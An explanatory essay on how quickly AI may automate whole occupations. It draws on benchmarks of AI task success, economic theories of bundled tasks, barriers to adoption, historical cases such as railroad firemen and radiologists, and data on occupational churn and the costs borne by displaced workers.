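Most machines that ended an occupation did one kind of task well, but few occupations consist mainly of one kind of task. Freund and Mann sorted American work into 38 kinds of task and found that a single kind takes up more than half of the working time in only 2 percent of occupations. AI may be different because the same system can write, calculate, read documents and use a computer. Several groups have measured how wide a range of tasks it can do.

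Murray's *How will AI automation hit* describes a study by Matthias Mertens and colleagues at the research group MIT FutureTech. They gave AI models more than 6,000 text-based tasks from the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, and experienced workers made more than 60,000 ratings of the answers. Depending on the model, between half and three-quarters of the answers were at least minimally sufficient without editing. On tasks that take a person an hour and a half, the best models' success rate rose from 60 percent in the second quarter of 2024 to over 70 percent in the third quarter of 2025.

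The researchers found that the failure rate halves every 2.2 to 2.8 years. If that continued, AI would succeed at 88 to 97 percent of most text-based tasks by 2030, a projection they regard as an upper bound. Cutting the failure rate from 30 percent to 1 percent would take nearly five halvings, so AI wouldn't reach 1 percent until the second half of the 2030s.

The last few percentage points of reliability matter when a job needs every task to go right. If AI succeeds at each of ten tasks 70 percent of the time, and its failures are unrelated, it completes all ten about 3 percent of the time. At 93 percent per task, it completes all ten about half the time, and at 99 percent, about 90 percent of the time. In practice, a person can catch some of the mistakes, but the job then still needs someone to check the work.

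The MIT study probably made tasks easier than they are at work, because the researchers supplied all the information each task required, which employees often have to find themselves. The tasks were also text-based, so the study left out physical work. Success varied by field, from below 50 percent in legal work to over 70 percent in the text-based parts of installation, maintenance and repair.

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to testing whole jobs. It measures how often AI agents, given freelance projects that clients had paid for, produce work at least as good as a professional's. In October 2025 the best agent met that standard on 2.5 percent of projects. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) reported 41.3 percent for Fable 5.2 in November 2026, and about 21 percent for Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

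A freelance project usually combines many tasks, so the rise in AI's success rate from one project in forty to two in five within 13 months is strong evidence that AI is becoming able to complete work from start to finish. But the success rate doesn't cover the client's work, such as deciding what to commission, explaining it and judging the result. A company that employs its own designers also pays them for some of that work. And a client cannot hand over two-fifths of its projects to AI unless it knows in advance which ones will succeed or pays someone to check the results.

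The evaluation group METR measures AI models by their time horizon. A model with a one-hour horizon succeeds half the time on tasks that would take a skilled person an hour. METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that horizons on its mostly software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models reach up to 27 hours on its newer tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour on its earlier tasks in March 2025.

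METR's finding that the length of tasks AI can handle doubles every few months is compatible with the MIT group's finding of gradual improvement. In the MIT data, making a task ten times longer lowered the success rate by only six or seven points, so a model that gains ten points can keep the same success rate on tasks roughly thirty times longer. The MIT group saw a ten-point gain in about 15 months, and at METR's pace, task length grows about thirtyfold in 15 to 18 months. A small improvement in reliability therefore goes with a large increase in the length of tasks AI can handle, and a job may depend on either.

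### One researcher's attempt to automate a job

In February, a researcher at Epoch AI, an institute that studies AI progress, had AI agents attempt three pieces of the researcher's own work. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) describes these attempts and gives the researcher's estimates of when an agent would do each task well enough for the work to be usable.

| Task | Result in February 2026 | Estimated chance by end of 2026 | Even odds by |
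|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuild an interactive website for a complex economic model | Working page with wrong results and missing features | 10% | late 2027 |
| Write an article from supplied data, with two rounds of comments | Readable, but with so many errors that rewriting was easier | 5% | late 2028 or early 2029 |
| Move a finished article from Google Docs to two websites | Main text copied to one site, footnotes invented | 10% | mid-2028 |

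The third task is the dullest and takes the researcher about two hours. One agent could not reliably copy and paste the text, and another nearly published a garbled version to more than ten thousand subscribers. Time horizons for work done by looking at a screen and clicking were 40 to 100 times shorter than METR's headline figures. If that gap still held in November, a 27-hour horizon would correspond to 16 to 40 minutes for this kind of work.

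Newer models have replaced the ones in the trial, so its results for particular tasks are probably out of date. At the time, the researcher expected time horizons of about a day by December, and METR's figure reached that by November.

The researcher also did not expect to be out of work once AI could do all three tasks, because the job would shift to whatever AI still did badly. For example, the staff used to prepare questions before recording a podcast. If AI wrote better questions, the hard part would become understanding them and asking good follow-ups. People often can't identify these bottlenecks until they run into them, so forecasts of automation that reduce a job to a few known tasks tend to be too early. The researcher still thought AI would eventually overcome the last bottlenecks.

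### The argument about the last task

Some of the people building AI expect it to do whole jobs soon. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* cites a warning by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that within five years AI could eliminate half of junior office jobs and raise unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent. The article compares this with a prediction by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would read scans better within five years, or perhaps ten. Ten years later, the United States has more than 500 approved AI products for medical imaging and a shortage of radiologists.

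Radiologists also check a scan against the patient's history, decide how urgent it is, explain the result and sign the report. Luis Garicano, Jin Li and Yanhui Wu argue in a 2026 book, *Messy Jobs*, that most jobs are bundles of tasks like this. Radiology is good evidence that improving one task need not shrink an occupation, but it is weaker evidence about present-day AI, because most of those 500 products do one narrow thing, such as flagging a possible tumour. Nobody has yet seen how radiologists fare against a system that can also read the history and write the report.

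Economists have made the "last task" reply more exact using the idea that the tasks in a job multiply each other's value. Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, points out that nobody wants a drummer who is mostly on the beat. Michael Kremer set out the theory in 1993 and named it after the O-ring, the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger.

*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) applies the theory to machines. In its model, a product's quality is the quality of all its tasks multiplied together, and a worker divides a fixed amount of time among the tasks that machines have not taken. Suppose, as an invented example, that a job has two tasks, and the quality of each is twice the share of the day the worker gives it. If the worker spends half the day on each, the product's quality is 1 × 1 = 1. If a machine does one task at a quality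 of 0.6, the worker can spend the whole day on the other and reach 2, which raises the product's quality to 0.6 × 2 = 1.2. Using the machine is therefore still profitable if it is cheap enough, even though it does its task worse than the worker did.

A second machine of the same quality would bring the product down to 0.36. To match the worker on the remaining task, the second machine would need a quality of 2, up from 1 before the first machine arrived, so automating one task has raised the standard for automating the next. The firm might accept a somewhat worse product to save the worker's wage, but the worker's time has become more valuable and pay can rise. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that the usual measures of exposure, which add up the risk task by task, overstate how many workers AI will displace.

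In the theory, firms may also have to automate several tasks together, even when machines improve smoothly. AT&T faced a similar choice with its telephone exchanges, since a switching machine on its own could cost more than it saved. The theory is therefore less reassuring for workers than it first seems. If it is right, a job may look secure for years while AI improves at each of its tasks, and then lose several of them at once.

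The order of the tasks matters as well. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) model a firm that can let AI run through several steps in a row in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*. They find that AI is more likely to do a step if it also does the neighbouring one, and that jobs whose AI-suited steps are scattered use less AI overall. They expect these patterns to grow stronger as AI becomes reliable enough for longer chains. If two occupations have the same share of exposed tasks, the one whose exposed tasks come in an unbroken run could then lose far more of its work.

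Automating the last task can also be possible but too expensive. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026) examines computer vision, software that interprets images. It could automate two of zoologists' tasks, which take up 13 percent of their time, but each involves telling apart more than 250 categories, such as animal species. Complete automation would cost more than it saved, so the cheapest option is to automate partially and have a person interpret the results. Where workers mainly inspect things and have few categories to tell apart, complete automation is worth the cost for more than 90 percent of the work that machines can do. These costs may fall if general-purpose AI removes the need to build a separate system for each task.

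The same reasoning appears in forecasts for the whole economy. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, estimate that machines' productivity on individual tasks has grown at least three percentage points a year faster than people's. Automation accounts for about half of past economic growth, according to a summary of their talk, Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026). But growth also depends on the tasks that still need people, which Jones and Tonetti call weak links. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, gives the example of a computer that can invert a matrix, a large table of numbers, almost instantly, while a person still has to decide which matrix is worth inverting. Large gains will come only once machines do the vast majority of the tasks that still need people.

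Critics mostly accept the logic but dispute the speed. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, notes that Jones and Tonetti's paper suggests output only 4 percent higher by 2040, while AI researchers expect large effects within decades or even years. In *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor assumes that automation will arrive earlier than Jones and Tonetti do, and so expects growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040, against 13 percent in their fastest scenario. The jump on the Remote Labor Index supports the critics on how fast AI is learning computer-based work, but it doesn't show how many weak links lie outside such work.

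Slow economic growth would not protect any particular occupation, however. The weak links that hold back output might be on building sites or in hospitals, while AI does everything that translators do. The economy would then grow modestly, but translation would still disappear as paid work. In the model in *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026), even an economy heading towards complete automation finishes slowly, because the share of tasks done by people falls as a power law. If that share fell in proportion to 1/t, for example, it would halve between years 10 and 20, then take until year 40 to halve again. But the share covers all tasks in the economy, so some occupations could still lose their last task early on.

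The last task left to people keeps an occupation going only if someone will pay for it and it stays within the occupation. Landlords would not pay for the company that elevator operators had given passengers. William Kerr, another economist who commented on the patent study, gives the example of a self-driving school bus. Parents will probably still want an adult on board to watch the children, but that adult might start lessons on the way and become a kind of teacher. The census would then show fewer bus drivers, even though someone was still watching the children.

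The tasks AI can't do also have to take enough hours to keep people employed. If AI did nine-tenths of the work of ten accountants and their clients wanted no more accounting than before, one accountant could do the rest. The other nine would lose their jobs, even though AI had automated only part of the occupation.

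## What slowed replacement in the past, and would it slow AI?

Employers have often taken decades to adopt a machine that could do an occupation's work. AT&T closed its last manual exchange about sixty years after its engineers first judged dial equipment good enough for big cities. Low wages, old equipment, the need to reorganise, customers' habits, union and legal protection, and the pace at which workers left have all delayed replacement. In office work, low wages and old equipment would probably slow AI much less than they slowed earlier machines. Legal protection could still slow it a great deal, and people disagree most about how much the need to reorganise would.

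### Cheap labour and costly machines

British mills had less reason to buy power looms while handloom weavers kept accepting lower pay. Office workers have little chance of undercutting AI in the same way, because an extra hour of AI work costs so little. The larger expense is often the time people spend checking it, which Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, build into their model of a firm's choice. In simplified form, the firm uses AI for a task if

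AI's running cost + (share of the task's time that checking takes × wage) < wage

Suppose a worker costs $40 an hour, AI does an hour's work for $4, and checking that work takes the worker 30 percent of an hour (invented figures). With AI, the work costs $4 + $12 = $16. A lower wage also makes the checking cheaper, so the worker would have to accept less than about $5.70 an hour to compete. If checking takes 95 percent of an hour, the work costs $42 with AI, and the firm keeps the worker at full pay. AI's unreliability therefore protects jobs far better than low wages do. Tawil (2026) points out in *The AI Labor Debate* that a firm may have to check everything an AI system produces even if 99 percent of it is right.

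Using AI brings other costs besides checking. In *The Human-AI Substitution Principle*, Banerjee, Singh and Bandyopadhyay (2026) add an allowance for errors, legal trouble and damage to the firm's reputation, and assume that the firm gives each task to whichever is cheaper, a person or AI. If AI's total cost falls steadily, the firm keeps the person until AI becomes cheaper, then hands over the whole task. This abrupt change depends on switching costing almost nothing, which was far from true at AT&T.

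Set-up costs are hardest on small firms, because a company with 200 bookkeepers can spread the cost of an AI system over much more work than a company with two. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, small and medium-sized firms employ 60 percent of the world's workers, and many lack the expertise or money to connect AI to their business. Software companies can lower these costs by selling the same finished product to thousands of small firms.

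High pay speeds replacement. Tawil notes that clients often pay more than $1,000 an hour for top lawyers, so law firms have a strong reason to use AI wherever they can. Hand spinners, elevator operators and telephone operators earned modest wages, but AI may be the first technology for replacing workers to threaten many of the best-paid occupations early on.

### The life of old equipment

Someone who already owns a working machine compares only its running cost with the full cost of a new one, because the old machine is already paid for. Suppose an old machine costs 50 a year to run, and a new one costs 30 to run plus 40 a year to buy and finance. If both cost the same to buy, a new business would choose the new machine, but the owner of the old one saves 20 a year by keeping it. American cinemas kept their film projectors for several years after digital ones were ready, until the studios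 helped pay for the change.

Offices need little new equipment to use AI, because it runs on their existing computers and internet connections. Anthropic (2025) says AI has spread rapidly partly because of this and partly because people can use it by typing or speaking, without special training. The new equipment is in data centres, which AI companies and their suppliers build and all their customers share, so a shortage there could still slow adoption for all of them. In Esposito and Zhang's model, the price of computing rises with demand, so a rush to automate makes AI more expensive for every firm.

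Old software can be harder to replace than old hardware. Tawil describes companies whose data are spread across dozens of programs and are often incomplete or in formats that don't match. American air traffic control still relies on technology from the middle of the twentieth century. Automating physical work such as plumbing would also require robots, so the lifespan and cost of equipment should matter as much there as they ever did.

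### Reorganising the work around the machine

When factories first bought electric motors, they often used one large motor to turn the same shafts and belts that a steam engine had turned. Most of the gains came later, when owners gave each machine its own motor and laid out the factory to suit the work. According to Tawil, this took more than forty years. Computers were faster, but one economist estimates that they still took 15 years to show up clearly in economic data (Lichtenberg 2026, *Goldman economist offers a reality check on AI adoption*).

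The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to follow this pattern. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2026), they argue that its effects on the economy will take decades, as electricity's did. A company first has to turn an AI model into a useful product, people have to learn to use it, and then organisations and sometimes laws have to change. Narayanan and Kapoor call these steps speed limits, and conclude that predictions of rapid, widespread job losses are unlikely to come true.

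Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's guide to their essay "AI as Normal Technology", published in their newsletter of the same name, says that AI's effects will be gradual even if its abilities advance rapidly. Readers often mistake this for a prediction that AI itself will stop improving. The guide says that neither a disappointing new model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's mind about the argument. Narayanan and Kapoor also think AI often speeds up the wrong part of the work. Earlier software has already made many office tasks quick, and the rest of the work may be waiting on a regulator, a court date or another department.

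Others argue that AI differs from electricity because it can help install itself, whereas an electric motor could not redesign a factory. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) sets out this argument, in which very capable systems would adapt to each organisation, learn on the job and solve the problems that stop people using them. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens adds that even if AI's effects are gradual at first, that doesn't put it in the same reference class as earlier technologies.

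Much of the work of installing AI is programming, such as cleaning up records, connecting databases and rewriting old software. AI is already good at this, as METR's results show, so it should shorten the delays caused by scattered data and old systems. It does less to shorten the delays that come from people having to agree on things, such as who answers for a mistake or which department gives up its budget. Narayanan and Kapoor base their argument on such outside limits, which AI cannot remove by improving its own design. They concede that they are more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself.

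Work may shift to AI even if established firms don't reorganise, because new firms can organise themselves around AI from the start and take their customers, much as digital cameras took the photo labs' business. Esposito and Zhang show that in the computer era, American firms that began employing people in 1978 or later had 42 percent of payroll jobs by 1998, while older firms lost a combined 5.7 million jobs. But this shift took twenty years, and many of the new firms succeeded for reasons unrelated to computers.

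### Using AI and reorganising around it

Generative AI has spread faster than the personal computer or the internet did, reaching about 53 percent of the population within three years of its mass-market launch, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. The comparison is a little unfair to the older technologies, because a household had to buy a computer, whereas anyone with a phone could open a free chatbot.

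Surveys of work give a more cautious picture. The first two rows of the table below come from Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* (2026). The figure for hours comes from Nielsen's *AI Use in the Real World*, and the figures for firms come from a Census Bureau survey analysed in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026).

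| Measure, United States | Share | Date |
|---|---|---|
| People who use generative AI at work or at home | 62% | May 2026 |
| Workers who use it for work | nearing 50% in two surveys, falling in a third | 2026 |
| Working hours in which people use AI | 5.2% | early 2026 |
| Firms that use AI in at least one business function | 18% | November 2025 to January 2026 |
| Firms that report cutting jobs because of it | 2% | November 2025 to January 2026 |

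If half of all workers use AI for 5.2 percent of total hours, the average user spends about four hours of a forty-hour week on it. That is a sizeable change in how people work, but a long way from taking over a job. But the time spent on AI has been rising. In a 2025 talk, *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan put it at between 0.5 and 3.5 percent of total hours.

Surveys disagree about how many firms use AI because they ask different people different questions. IP Carrier's *NBER Study Finds "No Productivity Impact" from AI So Far* (2026) describes a survey of executives in four countries in which about 70 percent of firms used AI, against 18 percent in the Census Bureau's survey. The Bureau's figure counts all firms equally, regardless of size, and the firms that use AI employ 32 percent of workers. In information, professional services and finance, 50 to 60 percent of very large firms use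 it. The executives' survey probably covers larger firms and a broader range of AI. Even so, more than 80 percent of the executives reported no effect on employment or productivity over three years.

Few firms have yet redesigned their work around AI as factory owners did with electricity. Bonney and colleagues found that 57 percent of the firms with AI use it in three business functions or fewer, and that 66 percent use it to help people with their tasks. Employment tended to fall in firms that had built AI into business functions and invested in their operations. After the researchers controlled for both factors, employment did not fall in firms whose workers merely used AI for tasks. The survey can't show that AI caused the losses, since a firm in trouble may turn to AI to cut costs. The pattern still fits the history of electricity and dial telephones, and it makes the share of firms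 that redesign their work a better early warning of job losses than the number of chatbot users.

Managers do not expect firms to adopt AI quickly. The Stanford lab reports that, on balance, only 4 percent of firms expect to go from using no AI to using some in the next three years. In surveys collected by the think tank AEI, managers blamed slow adoption on poor data, computer systems that don't connect, and the difficulty of measuring any benefit. AEI also describes a study of bank employees in which reassigning people among tasks raised simulated output by more than 7 percent, a gain that would require a bank to reorganise.

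Software developers adopted AI much faster than the average for the whole economy. Coding assistants became common among them within one to four years of release, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Developers could install the tools themselves and quickly see whether the code ran. Other occupations whose work is digital and easy to check might change nearly as fast, so the economy-wide average is a poor guide to how fast any one occupation will change.

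The speed of AI's improvement matters to workers even if the eventual technology is the same. In one of Esposito and Zhang's simulations, a sudden improvement in AI cuts paid hours by 4.6 percent at once. If the same improvement spreads over seven years, hours dip by about a quarter of a percent and recover after about seven years, because new products have time to create work.

### Customers who prefer people

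Customers' attachment to human service has usually delayed replacement by years. Elevator riders and telephone callers both got used to serving themselves.

Some people will resist AI for longer. Tawil expects therapists, judges and food service workers to be safe for the immediate future, partly because people want a human in these roles, and notes that many trials of AI order-taking at drive-through restaurants have failed. But customers may have disliked the AI's mistakes more than the absence of a person, and better software would fix those mistakes.

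Customers' preference for dealing with a person protects jobs only if they meet the worker and will pay more for one. Few people know or care who processes their insurance claim. Even when customers do care, many will switch to AI if it is much cheaper. If an hour with a human tutor costs $50 and an hour with an AI tutor costs $1, the parents who still choose the person may keep some tutors in work, but probably not most of them.

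### Locomotive firemen after the diesel

On a steam locomotive, the fireman fed the fire and kept up the boiler pressure while the engineer drove. Diesels have no fire to feed, and American railroads replaced nearly all their steam locomotives with them in the 1940s and 1950s, but firemen kept riding in the cab because their union insisted on it. The firemen's and engineers' unions even asked for an extra crew member in the engine rooms of diesels made up of several linked units, but government boards turned them down in 1943 and 1949.

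The railroads were losing business to trucks, buses and planes. In 1959 they began a publicity campaign against "featherbedding", or paying people for unnecessary work, which they claimed cost them $500 million a year. Time's *Railroads* reports that a presidential commission recommended in 1962 that the railroads gradually eliminate more than 40,000 firemen's jobs on freight trains and in rail yards. The commission's railroad and union members had argued so much that its five members from outside the industry wrote almost the whole report.

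The recommendations were not binding. The railroads accepted them reluctantly and the union members dissented, according to the *PEB 154 Report* by a Presidential Emergency Board, one of the panels that presidents appoint to examine railroad disputes. With a national strike approaching, Congress passed a law in 1963 that forced the two sides into arbitration, the first time it had done so to prevent a rail strike. According to Time, the arbitrators found that almost all of the 33,000 firemen on diesel freight and yard trains were "not necessary" and said the railroads should phase them out gradually. The Harvard Crimson (1963) put the cut at 90 percent of the jobs and reported that both union members of the arbitration board voted against it.

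The ruling still had conditions. A railroad could not run a yard locomotive without a fireman until it had fitted a working dead-man control, which stops the engine if the driver lets go. The union could also name some crews that would keep their firemen. The two sides were still in court over the award when the D.C. Circuit appeals court decided *Bhd. of Locomotive Firemen & Enginemen v. Bangor & Aroostook R.R.* (1969). The Presidential Emergency Board's *PEB 177 Report* later said that even after years of work by leading labour experts, the railroads and the union had not agreed on a solution.

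Railroad firemen kept most of their jobs for a decade or more after diesel locomotives had eliminated their work. Their protection was unusually strong because every train had to carry a fireman, however little he did. The union could also threaten to stop the country's freight, which gave presidents a reason to seek a compromise. But once the railroads' finances worsened and the government lost patience, the same threat led Congress to intervene on the employers' side.

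New York's newspaper printers won job guarantees because publishers could not easily print a paper without them. Few of the workers most exposed to AI could win similar guarantees. Most American office workers have no union, and their employers can often move the work to another office or buy it from another firm. Claims processors who formed a union would have less bargaining power if AI could already process the claims.

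### Radiologists since 2016

Licences and liability law help protect professionals from replacement, as strikes did for railway workers. Radiologists are the best-known test of that protection, because Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training them. The magazine Prospect reports that the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, has increased its number of radiologists by 55 percent since 2016, while using more than 250 AI models, most of them in radiology.

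Legal barriers account for part of this. Licensing rules in medicine, law and finance restrict which tasks AI may perform, and Tawil notes that nobody has settled who is liable when AI makes a serious mistake. Narayanan and Kapoor add that malpractice suits, professional codes and medical device regulation discourage doctors from handing decisions to AI. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that AI systems that match human diagnosis in research often need three to five more years for approval, training and integration into hospitals. Ten years have passed since Hinton's prediction, so approval alone can't explain why there are more radiologists.

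Growing demand explains at least as much. The Mayo Clinic's rise of 55 percent over about nine years is about 5 percent a year. If the number of scans grows at that rate, AI has to raise each radiologist's output by 5 percent a year just to keep employment flat. To halve the number of radiologists in ten years, it would have to raise each one's output by about 12.5 percent a year, more than tripling it over the decade. The Mayo Clinic may have grown faster than other hospitals, but the shortage of radiologists is national.

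The legal protection for radiologists is also weaker than the firemen's in one respect. A rule that a doctor must sign every report guarantees work for some radiologists but doesn't limit how many reports one doctor may sign. If checking an AI report took a tenth of the time a report takes now, a hospital with the same number of scans could obey the law with a tenth of its radiologists. Present AI tools are too narrow to test this. The firemen's rule fixed the number of workers per train, and only a similar limit on reports per doctor would protect radiologists in the same way.

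A licence can therefore stop AI from ending a profession, but the profession can still shrink. Governments can also change the rules if they come to blame them for high prices or long waits, as Congress did with the firemen. Doctors and lawyers are well organised and would fight such changes, and the fight could last many years.

### How fast workers leave

Employers who want fewer workers can lay people off or stop replacing those who leave. In the second case, attrition sets the pace. If a share a of the workforce leaves each year and nobody replaces them, the number left after t years is

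N(t) = N0 × (1 − a)^t

and half of them have gone after ln(0.5) ÷ ln(1 − a) years.

| Share leaving each year | Years until half have gone | Years until 90 percent have gone |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 13.5 | 44.9 |
| 10% | 6.6 | 21.9 |
| 20% | 3.1 | 10.3 |

An occupation with high turnover can shrink quickly without any layoffs. Displaced occupations have typically halved in ten years, a loss of only about 7 percent a year. An employer who loses 20 percent of the staff each year could therefore replace two-thirds of the leavers and still halve the workforce in a decade. The people who lose out are then mostly those who would have applied for the jobs, and layoff counts don't include them.

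Attrition slows replacement only where something prevents layoffs, such as a union contract, a law or the employer's fear of bad publicity. Attrition itself slows when other jobs are scarce, because fewer people quit.

Turnover among settled workers is lower than the highest figures in the table. *Individual Consequences of Occupational Decline* (Edin, Evans and colleagues, 2022) followed Swedes who were aged 25 to 36 in 1985. In 2013, 29 percent were still in the same occupation, so about 4 percent left each year. Those who started in an occupation that later declined were roughly half as likely to have stayed, which implies that 6 or 7 percent left each year. Beginners and people near retirement leave faster, so a whole occupation would shrink somewhat faster than this group did.

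### What decline has cost the workers

Edin and colleagues compared the careers of Swedes in declining occupations with those of similar people whose occupations did not decline. They counted an occupation as declining if its employment in the United States had fallen by at least 25 percent since the mid-1980s, and confirmed that the same occupations had done badly in Sweden. Between 1986 and 2013, workers who started in declining occupations earned 2 to 5 percent less in total. They also lost two to six months of employment, out of an average of about 23 years.

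The lower figures come from comparing people in similar occupations and industries, which makes the comparison fairer but leaves smaller differences in how much their occupations shrank. The losses built up over years and were worst in the recessions of the early 1990s and late 2000s. Unemployment accounted for about a third of the lost working time.

Workers in the bottom third of their occupation's pay scale lost more than the average, 8 to 11 percent of their earnings. A simple economic theory predicts the reverse, that the best typists lose most, because they give up a skill that paid well and may be only average at the next job. Edin and colleagues suggest that the less able workers had more trouble finding a new job. People who had left a declining occupation did not clearly do better than those who stayed.

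Workers in the United States lost about as much as those in Sweden, despite having weaker unions and less generous retraining, so these institutions may not explain why Sweden's losses were modest. *Declining Occupations and Career Outcomes in the United States* (Barth, Hoen and colleagues, 2026) linked the 2000 census to employment records up to 2020 for more than 2.4 million people. Those who began in an occupation that shrank by at least 25 percent earned about 5 percent less over the period, even though they worked slightly more quarters. They seem to have stayed in work by accepting lower pay. Whether a parent's occupation had been growing or shrinking was much less closely related to their children's occupations. A companion study, *Declining Occupations and Career Outcomes in Norway* (Barth, Hoen and colleagues, 2026), found a loss of 4.7 percent between 2007 and 2024.

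Results were similar in three countries with different labour laws, so the finding is solid for slow decline, which is mostly what those countries had. An occupation that loses 25 percent of its jobs in thirty years has a half-life of about 72 years. Employers can manage that by hiring slightly fewer people, and workers have most of a career to move to other work.

The costs would probably be much higher if an occupation shrank as quickly as video rental did at its worst. With a half-life of three years, it would lose 21 percent of its workers every year. If 6 or 7 percent left on their own, employers would have to lay off about one worker in seven each year, even if they hired no one. Workers laid off in mass layoffs generally lose more than the Swedes did. Job Market Monitor (2019) quotes a warning from an earlier version of the Swedish study that future declines may be less gradual than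 those it measured.

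## What happens when many occupations shrink at once?

Workers in declining occupations have usually lost only modest amounts of income, because they could move to occupations that were growing. If many occupations shrank together, displaced workers would have fewer places to go. The United States has already gone through very large shifts between occupations, especially as farming stopped being the most common job, without lasting mass unemployment. The dispute about AI is over whether it will also do the work that displaced workers would move to.

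### How to measure occupational churn

Occupational churn measures how much the mix of occupations changes over a period. Deming and colleagues calculate it from each occupation's share of employment:

churn = the sum, over all occupations, of |share at the end − share at the start|

The vertical bars mean that a fall counts the same as a rise. The table works through an invented country with three occupations.

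| Occupation | Workers at start | Workers after ten years | Share at start | Share after ten years | Change in share (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farmers | 500 | 520 | 50% | 40% | 10 |
| Factory workers | 300 | 416 | 30% | 32% | 2 |
| Clerks | 200 | 364 | 20% | 28% | 8 |
| All | 1,000 | 1,300 | 100% | 100% | 20 |

Churn is 20 points. Every point that one occupation loses is gained by another, so half the churn, 10 points of employment, shifted between occupations. Nobody in this country had to lose a job, because the number of farmers grew and new workers could have filled all the extra jobs in factories and offices.

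In *False Alarmism*, Robert Atkinson and John Wu of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, instead compared the number of workers in each occupation with the number it would have had if it had grown as fast as total employment. In the example, total employment grew by 30 percent. At that rate 500 farmers would have become 650, so the actual 520 leaves a gap of 130. Factory workers are 26 above their expected number and clerks 104 above. The gaps, whether above or below, add up to 260, which is 26 percent of the original 1,000 jobs. This is higher than 20 percent because a growing workforce magnifies the same shift in shares. That raises the figures for the nineteenth century, when the American workforce grew by more than 40 percent a decade.

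Atkinson and Wu also calculated a stricter version of churn, which ignores occupations that grow more slowly than average but don't lose workers. By this measure, the farmers don't count and churn is 13 percent.

Both methods measure only the mix of occupations among people counted as workers. If every occupation lost half its workers, the shares would stay the same and churn would be zero. A history of churn therefore can't show whether displaced workers found new jobs, and it could miss mass job loss, the outcome people fear most from AI.

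### The American record since 1850

More than 40 percent of American workers were farmers or farm labourers in 1880, and about 3 percent were in 1970. Deming and colleagues describe this as a steady fall of about 4 percentage points a decade. As the share shrank, each decade's loss became a larger fraction of what remained. Between 1880 and 1900 the share fell by nearly 8 points, a rate that would halve it in about sixty years. Between 1940 and 1970 it fell by more than 13 points, a rate that would halve it in about twelve years. By then farming was shrinking almost as fast as the telephone companies' switchboard workforce, but it employed many times more people.

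The years from 1940 to 1970 had more churn than any other period in the series. Besides the fall in farming, transport workers went from 15 to 8 percent of employment as cars replaced railroads, while construction, repair, office and professional work grew. In 1964 President Lyndon Johnson set up a commission on automation, which recommended that the country guarantee a minimum income to support workers through the coming change. The predicted widespread job losses did not happen, and a larger share of the population has a job now than in 1964, partly because more women do paid work.

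Deming and colleagues measured the least occupational change from 1990 to 2017, a period that includes the spread of the internet. Atkinson and Wu's longer series shows a similar slowdown. The figures below use their first method, once with the 1950 census categories and once with the more detailed 2010 categories.

| Period | Churn per decade, 1950 categories | Churn per decade, 2010 categories |
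|---|---|---|
| 1850–1870 | over 50% | – |
| 1920–1980 | above 25% | 46% in the 1960s, the peak |
| 1980s and 1990s | around 20% | – |
| 2000s | 14% | 18% |
| 2010–2015 (five years only) | 6% | 10% |

The two ends of this table are less reliable than the middle. The 1850 census did not record the occupations of women or enslaved people, so some of the early churn probably reflects changes in who was counted. The stricter method also cuts the 1850s figure from 60 to 30 percent, because almost every occupation was growing. The last row covers only half a decade, and doubling its figures gives 12 and 20 percent, about the same as the 2000s. The early 2010s were therefore calm, but probably not the record low that *False Alarmism* presents.

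The most recent figures have a similar problem in the opposite direction. Deming and colleagues found more churn between 2010 and 2022 than in any period since the 1970s, and slightly more still between 2010 and 2024. But both periods are longer than the decades they are compared with, so more change could accumulate, and both include the pandemic.

For displaced workers, the number of jobs lost matters more than churn. By Atkinson and Wu's count, job losses in shrinking occupations equaled almost 9 percent of all jobs in the 1940s, the worst decade, and averaged 5.9 percent a decade over the twentieth century. Even in the 1940s, then, losses averaged less than 1 percent of jobs a year, a pace that attrition could largely absorb. Many occupations have shrunk at the same time, but the historical record contains no case of this happening quickly across the whole economy.

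### Where displaced workers went

Transformer's *Why no one can agree on what AI will do to jobs* sets out the case for expecting AI not to cause mass unemployment. People predicted mass unemployment from the steam engine, electricity, farm machinery and cash machines, among others, and were wrong each time, although many displaced workers suffered hardship.

Atkinson and Wu argue that the savings from a machine create jobs elsewhere. Prices fall or wages rise, people spend the difference, and the businesses they buy from hire more workers. This doesn't require the machine's makers to hire many people. They can't hire as many as the machine displaces, because nobody would buy a machine that took as much labour to build as it saved. By Atkinson and Wu's coding, which rests on their own judgement about each occupation, technology directly eliminated more jobs than it created in every decade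 from 1850 to 2010.

In the 1960s, productivity and median wages both rose by more than 30 percent, and four kinds of work accounted for 56 percent of net job growth: cleaning buildings, moving goods and materials, cleaning homes, and secretarial work. None was a high-technology job. These replacement jobs grew because people and firms had more money to spend and no machine of the time could do the work.

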